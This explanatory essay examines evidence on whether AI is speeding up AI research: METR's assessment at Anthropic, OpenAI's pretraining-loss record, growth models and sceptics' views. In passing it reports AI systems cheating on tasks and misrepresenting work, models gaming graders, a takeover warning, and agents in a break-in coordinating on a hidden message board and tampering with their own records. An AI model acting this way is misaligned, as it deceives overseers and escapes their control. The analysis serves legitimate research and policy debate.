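By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, and AI would improve as much in about five weeks as it currently does in a year. Taken literally, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months, but the authors accept that this could not happen, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another.

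The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the calculation assumes that neither chips nor data run short. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so the researchers may have credited better software with gains that came from more chips. The researchers say the evidence on chips is mixed. An explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and the researchers don't know whether this is true.

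They write that productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger" an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. To cross that threshold, AI would have to be able to keep its own progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. Today's systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

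### What the authors ask for

The authors want governments to act before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen, because safeguards can take years to set up and an explosion might take only months. They first want AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need the spending figures to estimate *r* properly. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, as American regulators do with nuclear plants and large banks.

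They also want governments to be able to slow an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research organisation where Chan works, mentions a speed limit on capabilities growth, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without falling behind. The authors admit that governments could abuse such powers, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one. They also ask for emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control over AI, and for ways to stop whoever has the strongest AI from escaping the usual checks on power.

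These requests make sense only if there is still time. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," the authors write, "the window for action may close."

Less than three weeks after the paper came out, Clark told the IMF in Bangkok that the singularity was here. This is consistent with the paper, because he meant sense (b) and the paper is about sense (c), which he still expected to come later. But Clark does blur the distinction. A week before the paper appeared, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 473* of "the next phase of the AI takeoff", a common name for the explosion itself, as if an earlier phase had already happened.

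According to a Chinese news report by 董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in a post on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. A takeover isn't the same as a singularity in any of the four senses, and it might not require an intelligence explosion. But people's old knowledge of how the world works would certainly be of little use after one, and Christiano describes it as a future risk.

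### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gave the opposing view its name. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not an insult. They reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

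Their main argument is about diffusion, which is how a technology spreads and changes the way people live and work. A new technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society, and better AI models directly speed up only the earliest. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. Researchers invent large language models. A company turns them into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Eventually people adapt to what is now possible, and software becomes extremely personalised.

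Each stage has its own speed limit. Suppose researchers develop a model that reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

- *Invention.* The limits are ideas, data and computing power, so AI that helps with research could shorten this stage a great deal.
- *Products.* A company has to make the model work with hospital records and cope with unusual patients, and then satisfy a regulator. Testing sets the pace, because a model can do brilliantly on a benchmark and still be too unreliable for a ward.
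- *Adoption.* Radiologists have to learn when to trust the product and when to overrule it. They learn no faster because the model is cleverer.
- *Reorganisation.* The hospital has to change who does what, how it trains junior doctors, and who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. This involves negotiations, insurers and sometimes new laws.

Most of the benefit arrives in the last stage. Until then, a hospital whose radiologists recheck every scan the AI reads gets mainly a second opinion, and an expensive one. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept almost any claim about what the models can do and still expect the transformation to take decades.

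Software is the best test so far, because programmers took up AI so quickly. In a note from late September 2026, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier, many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, and neither has happened. Teams release software moderately faster, but he says it is unclear whether users are better off, and companies are still discovering problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. This evidence supports his view of reorganisation but fits less well with the idea that adoption must be slow, since these companies handed nearly all their coding to AI within about a year.

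The diffusion argument is strongest against sense (a), a break in long-term trends such as economic output, because most of the economy consists of organizations like the hospital. It is much weaker against sense (c), because an AI company invents the model, builds the product and is its own first customer, so it doesn't have to persuade cautious radiologists to use it. If AI research did begin to run away, the company's researchers could be using models several generations newer before the hospital had finished its first trial.

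### Narayanan on the runaway loop

Narayanan wrote his note in response to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research AI now does with little supervision. He doesn't think the chart implies that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence is close, because there are several gaps between what it measures and either of those.

Handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and even if every task were automated, people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. More output also does not guarantee faster progress. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and their ideas converge. Even if progress did speed up, that might not lead to further speedups, and if it did, he expects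 bottlenecks outside AI to prevent superintelligence.

So he denies that sense (c) is close. He also denies that automating all the tasks in most office jobs would cause a sudden break, so he rejects a dramatic version of sense (a). He has long predicted this, and the results of 2026 haven't changed his mind.

They do seem to have affected how he argues for it. His own group found that AI agents doing open-ended research lacked creativity and judgement, but he now sets those findings aside because AI may soon overcome such limits. He argues instead that people remain the bottleneck, and he wants them to remain one so that they stay in control. He thinks a closed loop of AI improving AI would put this at risk, and that governments should regulate the loop rather than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He is close to Hinton and Clark on this, though he thinks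 the danger is much further away.

He also quotes a new post in which OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", two months after Altman announced the singularity. The statements are compatible if Altman meant something short of a fully autonomous loop, but OpenAI's is much easier to check.

It is hard to see what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds quickly. In their 2025 guide, they warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, impressive models don't count against it either. The view is consistent, but the evidence that could refute it has to come from the wider economy, which is where they expect change to take longest. Others have attacked the loop more directly, including the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence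 explosion”?*

### Is the word being stretched?

Some critics object mainly to the language. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. If Claude writes code and Anthropic's engineers use it to train the next Claude, then what has improved itself is arguably Anthropic, including its staff and chips. Toolmakers have always used their tools to make better ones. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned a report on its progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and then redacted the report's most useful evidence.

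Altman's announcement in July drew similar objections. Mullick's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (2026) reports that some experts replied that AI systems still rely on people to set goals, build infrastructure and judge results. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said no because AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter, which denies sense (c). But people who share part of this diagnosis can still expect a singularity soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

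The break-in at Hugging Face, which was part of the news Musk was responding to in July, divided people in the same way. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft saw no evidence of superintelligence or the singularity in it, only crude automated hacking and poor security, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Chan and colleagues use the same incident to illustrate loss of control. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own records. Crowcroft may be right about the hacking, but the incident is no less worrying, because agents don't need superintelligence to break in where security is poor.

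Marcus rejects the claim outright and has for years expected AI to run into limits. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks would not become reliable on their own and that developers should combine them with older methods based on symbols and rules. Clark seems to mock such forecasts in the subtitle of *Import AI 473*, "Is the wall AI is hitting in the room with us right now?" This year's results in mathematics make a general wall hard to believe in. But Marcus can reasonably reply that many of the best systems now write programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools of the kind he recommended.

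Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has a different objection. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that machines need an internal "world model" to predict what will happen and plan their actions, and that enlarging language models would not be enough. If he is right, today's language models would not lead to a singularity in sense (c), however quickly they improved. The mathematical results are weaker evidence against LeCun than against Marcus, because a proof requires no knowledge of how objects fall or break. Hassabis agrees that AGI will have to understand the physical world, but expects companies to achieve this within a few years.

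The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has lost patience with people who keep changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. Now that both have happened, he writes, sceptics claim that nobody ever doubted they would, and name a new feat that would really convince them.

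This is a fair complaint about anyone who named those feats and then changed their mind. It doesn't apply to Narayanan, who judges AI by its effects on the world. Aaronson's signs were also meant as warnings, which come before the event. His argument therefore supports Hinton's view that an explosion may be close more than it supports Altman's view that we are already in the singularity.

### Same test, different verdicts

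Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the singularity. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* describes it as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. An expert at the Technion, an Israeli university, thought Altman might be right by that standard. The Sydney experts asked whether AI could make itself smarter and said no, so both answers could be correct.

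But people can also agree on the definition and still disagree. In August, van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported on two South African experts who accepted the same test and reached different verdicts. A better definition would not settle an argument like theirs, because what remains is a disagreement about the facts or how to weigh them. Five factual questions divide the camps:

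1. *Is AI speeding up AI research?* Chan and colleagues point to the growing share of research that AI does. Narayanan replies that doing more of the work is not the same as making faster progress.
2. *Can the speed-up feed itself?* This depends on whether *r* is really above 1, and on whether chips, data or slow experiments get in the way first.
3. *Is science accelerating?* Clark thinks AI has begun to speed up science in general. Narayanan suspects that it may produce more papers and less progress.
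4. *Is the economy accelerating?* The Collisons see a break in trend in the number of new firms. If the diffusion argument is right, output and productivity should show little change for years.
5. *Are people keeping up?* Clark says they are already struggling to. Narayanan expects them to remain involved at enough points to stay in control, provided nobody closes the loop.

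## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Narayanan's objection is that doing more of the work is not the same as making faster progress. A list of the tasks AI now does inside an AI company, however long, therefore doesn't show that research has sped up. The useful measure is *AI research acceleration*, meaning how many times faster AI capability improves now than in a stated earlier period. Even this ratio doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, because a company might also speed up by hiring many more researchers or buying many more chips.

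Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little to go on except the companies' own figures. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of its models' training going back to GPT-3.5.

### Counting code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its products and tools.

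A larger problem is that research is only partly a matter of writing code. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week on code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a week's work takes

0.5 / 8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.56 of a week,

so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. That researcher still needs chips to run experiments on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a simple model of this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out. Progress in AI software is proportional to

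(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If the number of chips stays the same, 1.8 times the labour gives 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4 times the progress. An eightfold rise in code therefore makes progress only about 40% faster. The half-and-half week is made up for this example, and researchers may well do more of the tasks that have become faster, which would raise the result. But estimates do tend to be smaller for overall progress than for engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier essay, put the speed-up at 1.6 times in engineering and about 1.15 times in overall AI progress.

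Asking researchers how much faster they work isn't much better. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also noted from its own past research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

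METR has also tried to measure the effect with controlled trials. Using data from early 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It started a larger trial that August, but as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have understated the benefit. By 2026 nobody had a good up-to-date measurement of how much AI helps one programmer, let alone a whole company.

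### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) focused on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to make models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

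METR had unusual but limited access. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and was not given the chance. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence it could publish.

The main measurement uses a *capabilities index*, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that already scores 95% has almost no room to gain. An index avoids this by linking old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones through models tested on both. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

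METR plotted each model's AECI score by date. For models that never reached the public, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. It then compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the later rate at about 29 points a year. METR found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, which would put the earlier rate at about 15 points a year.

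At 1.9 times the old pace, a year holds

1.9 × 12 = 22.8 months

of earlier-style progress, so nearly two old years. METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Difficulty has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the step from a hard problem to a very hard one is as large as the step from an easy one to a hard one. If the steps between harder problems are larger, recent models have improved more, and the acceleration looks bigger. Under alternative assumptions, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

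The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The same year then produces 16.8 months of progress at the earlier pace, so acceleration adds less than five months instead of almost eleven. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The apparent speedup could also be a single jump. Claude Mythos, a larger line of models that arrived in 2026, scored well above the old trend. If Anthropic moved up a size once, its scores would jump and then keep climbing at the old rate, and a line fitted through the jump would overstate the lasting rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could still make this case from the public models alone, but not after adding the newer, unreleased ones. dprkay fitted a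 jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that this matched the scores quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times the old one.

| Calculation | Times the old pace | Earlier-style progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | 22.8 months |
| METR, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 16.8 months |
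| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus steeper slope | 1.63 | 19.6 months |

All of these are above 1, though the lowest is only slightly above. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which is not public.

They also limited the conclusion to "well-specified tasks", ones with clear instructions and an answer somebody can grade. News reports tended to omit this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reported without this qualification that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and developers train models on similar ones, so progress is likely to be quickest there.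 It is unknown how far the same gains extend to messier work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. This is about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), which leaves a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, the same share implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3 times.

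The evaluators considered several other causes and were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one Anthropic researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

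Tadepalli objects that METR's 80% includes progress that should be credited to the chips researchers use to test ideas, which are separate from those that train the finished model. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company doubles its experimental chips to match. In Greenblatt's model, the extra labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, and the extra chips bring the total to 2. AI's direct share of that doubling is 55%, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half, and says the result doesn't depend on this exact equation.

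This is partly an argument about whether to credit the chips or AI, since the company would have had less use for the chips without AI. The distinction matters because chips must be manufactured and bought, so a speed-up that needs more of them every year is easier to slow down than one that comes from software alone. Tadepalli takes his result as a reason for governments to restrict the computing power used for research.

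Epoch AI also found an earlier break in its index, in April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast. The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break reflected progress in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, and Anthropic's speedup may have come when it began large-scale reasoning training.

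Nobody credits AI coding assistants for OpenAI's break, because they weren't good enough in 2024, so it is fair to ask why a similar break at Anthropic should have a different cause. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it also thinks AI was not the main cause at first. If so, either the original cause faded as AI's help grew, or the line has been bending upwards but there are too few models to show it yet. More models should help to settle this, because a one-time change in training method would give a steeper line that stays straight, while growing help from better AI should make the line keep curving upwards.

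Readers cannot check how METR settled on 80%. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz says the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The AECI chart gives unreleased models labels such as "Model 2", so outsiders can redraw the lines, as dprkay did, but can't test the scores.

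This weakens the report but does not make it worthless. METR accepted no fee and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the dispute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of the conclusions, Brinsa reports. He thinks AI has made the company faster but finds it hard to determine by how much, and he conceded that the redactions leave outsiders less to verify.

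### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to care whether the number is 1.9 or 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects two things:

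- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The claim deserves more weight than a podcast remark because investors can sue over false statements in an S-1.

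Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable, since the rule requires a doubling that is *plausibly* due to AI, not one that AI produced alone. If AI had to account for the whole doubling, a speed-up of 1.7 from AI would be too small. METR's baseline period also differs slightly from Anthropic's. AI may already have been helping somewhat by 2025, and a later, faster baseline makes any acceleration look smaller.

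Anthropic had been moving towards this position for months. Its public Risk Report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in that claim, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further gains. According to Brinsa, the private version was even less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

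METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates. But the episode does show how much a published phrase can obscure when a company has estimates on both sides of a threshold it set itself.

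### Faster than the forecasters expected

Several people who study this closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central figure is well above that, though 1.3 is within the range its evaluators said wouldn't surprise them.

Greenblatt had already written down what would change his mind. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took up a reported fourfold gain in staff productivity. He thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but the rest of the essay's title promises that, if it were true, "I would radically shorten my timelines". In his own model with a fixed supply of chips, a fourfold rise in labour would give

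4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times

the software progress. Working backwards, a speed-up of 1.7 would need about 2.6 times the labour. METR's estimate therefore lies between what Greenblatt expected and what he said would change his forecast radically.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research, did revise their forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They call the METR report the biggest single reason for moving their expected date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Their revision depends heavily on the 80% guess, the part of METR's assessment that is hardest for outsiders to check.

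Mowshowitz was surprised that people were surprised, because the information was already public for anyone who trusted Anthropic. Six weeks before the METR report, the company had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for a new model, and in a later document it put the figure at about 1.7.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI became the second company to provide evidence on 22 November, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. A base model is the result of the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict what comes next. Pachocki regards the ability to predict text as the source of the intelligence that later methods harness, and wants companies to use pretraining loss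 for shared safety limits.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences are larger than they look because the scale is logarithmic. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among e^0.91 ≈ 2.5 equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

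*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The paper notes that standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

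The sevenfold speedup is measured against an unusually slow period, so it is less dramatic than it sounds beside METR's figure for Anthropic. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. gw calls this explanation the hypothesis to beat.

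A rough calculation supports taking it seriously. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year. If the stall only postponed progress, this long-run average is a better guide than either line. It is about twice the slow rate, rather than seven times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, perhaps because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

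Pretraining loss also misses capability gains from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a difference due largely to RL. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but listed this omission among its drawbacks as a basis for limits.

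Capability can rise while loss stands still, but the reverse seems to have happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, while Epoch AI's ECI and METR's own index stayed on theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note of 5 December that proposes a reason. METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with a much better base may not gain a correspondingly higher score from long reasoning. METR describes this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

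The tests behind such indexes are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it reveals little about why. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later, and writes that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in an avalanche as soon as 2027.

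### What models achieve on their own

So far, AI working on its own does much better research when the goal is clear than when the question is open-ended.

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A model doing this task can time the code after each change and immediately see whether it helped.

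AI has done worse at open-ended research. In the experiment that led Clark to warn of a delayed singularity, AI agents handled the engineering of two research projects well but produced nothing original, and Narayanan's own group found that such agents lacked creativity and judgement. In its May review, METR cited evidence, including its own tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields.

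Two projects are a small sample, and Anthropic has built stronger models since Opus 4.6. But even if AI systems are weak at independent research, that is consistent with METR's finding of faster progress, because assisting a researcher and replacing one require different abilities. A researcher might take half a day to choose an idea, two days to program the experiment, one day to run it and half a day to interpret the result, for a total of four days. If an AI system did the programming in an hour or two, each idea would take little more than two days, and the researcher could test almost twice as many in a month.

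Say that each idea has a 5% chance of working. Ten ideas give a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of at least one success, and twenty give about 64%. The researcher is now much more likely to find something, though the AI hasn't had a single idea of its own. Left alone with the same equipment, the AI might run the experiments even faster but choose ideas with a 0.5% chance of working. Twenty of those give less than a 10% chance of any success. If it also reports failures as successes, somebody has to check its work as well.

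In the same example, even if programming took no time, each idea would still take two days. The researcher could work at most twice as fast unless AI also did the choosing and interpreting or more chips shortened the run. Real research is less tidy, but this limit explains why tests of AI working unaided matter so much for judging whether the speed-up can reinforce itself. Anthropic staff interviewed by METR in the autumn mostly described AI helping people do research, but they also reported early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

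## Can the speed-up feed itself?

If Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, that is a single increase in pace, whereas in a runaway loop the pace would keep increasing. A year or two of faster progress isn't enough to tell which is happening, because several patterns of growth look alike at first.

Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every 12 months, so that each year the same chips do twice as much useful work.

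- *A one-time gain.* The company gets an AI tool that doubles the pace of research, and the tool never improves. For a while, software doubles every six months. But researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth slips back towards one doubling a year. The company stays ahead of where it would have been, but it doesn't keep pulling further ahead.
- *Steady exponential growth.* Software doubles every six months and goes on doing so. After five years it is about a thousand times as efficient, instead of 32 times. That is enormous, but anyone can extend the line with a ruler and logarithmic paper.
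- *Accelerating growth.* The doublings take 6 months, then 5, then 4.2. Only this pattern is a runaway loop, the singularity in sense (c).

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call accelerating growth "self-sustaining" if it needs no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They also warn of growth spurts, which look like acceleration and then fade. Suppose that training a model requires two programs, each using half the computing power, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so training is about twice as efficient. Improving the same program further would then save almost nothing. They consider such spurts likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others.

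### The standard model

Most of the argument uses an equation adapted from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the level of software and *L* is research effort, then

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a.

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent *a* measures how much additional effort increases that speed. If *a* = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and if *a* is lower, the speed less than doubles. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* = 0, the same effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. If *b* = 1, each doubling of software halves the percentage improvement from the same effort.

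While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring and budgets. Steady growth in effort then produces steady growth in software, and the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort equals *a*/*b*. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. Researchers estimate it by comparing the two growth rates in historical data.

Once AI does all the research, *L* no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives a growth rate of A^(a−b), which increases as software improves only if *a* exceeds *b*, that is, if *r* exceeds 1.

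*Illustration 1: a = 1.2, b = 1, so r = 1.2.* Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Infinitely many doublings would take

12 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months,

or a little under eight years.

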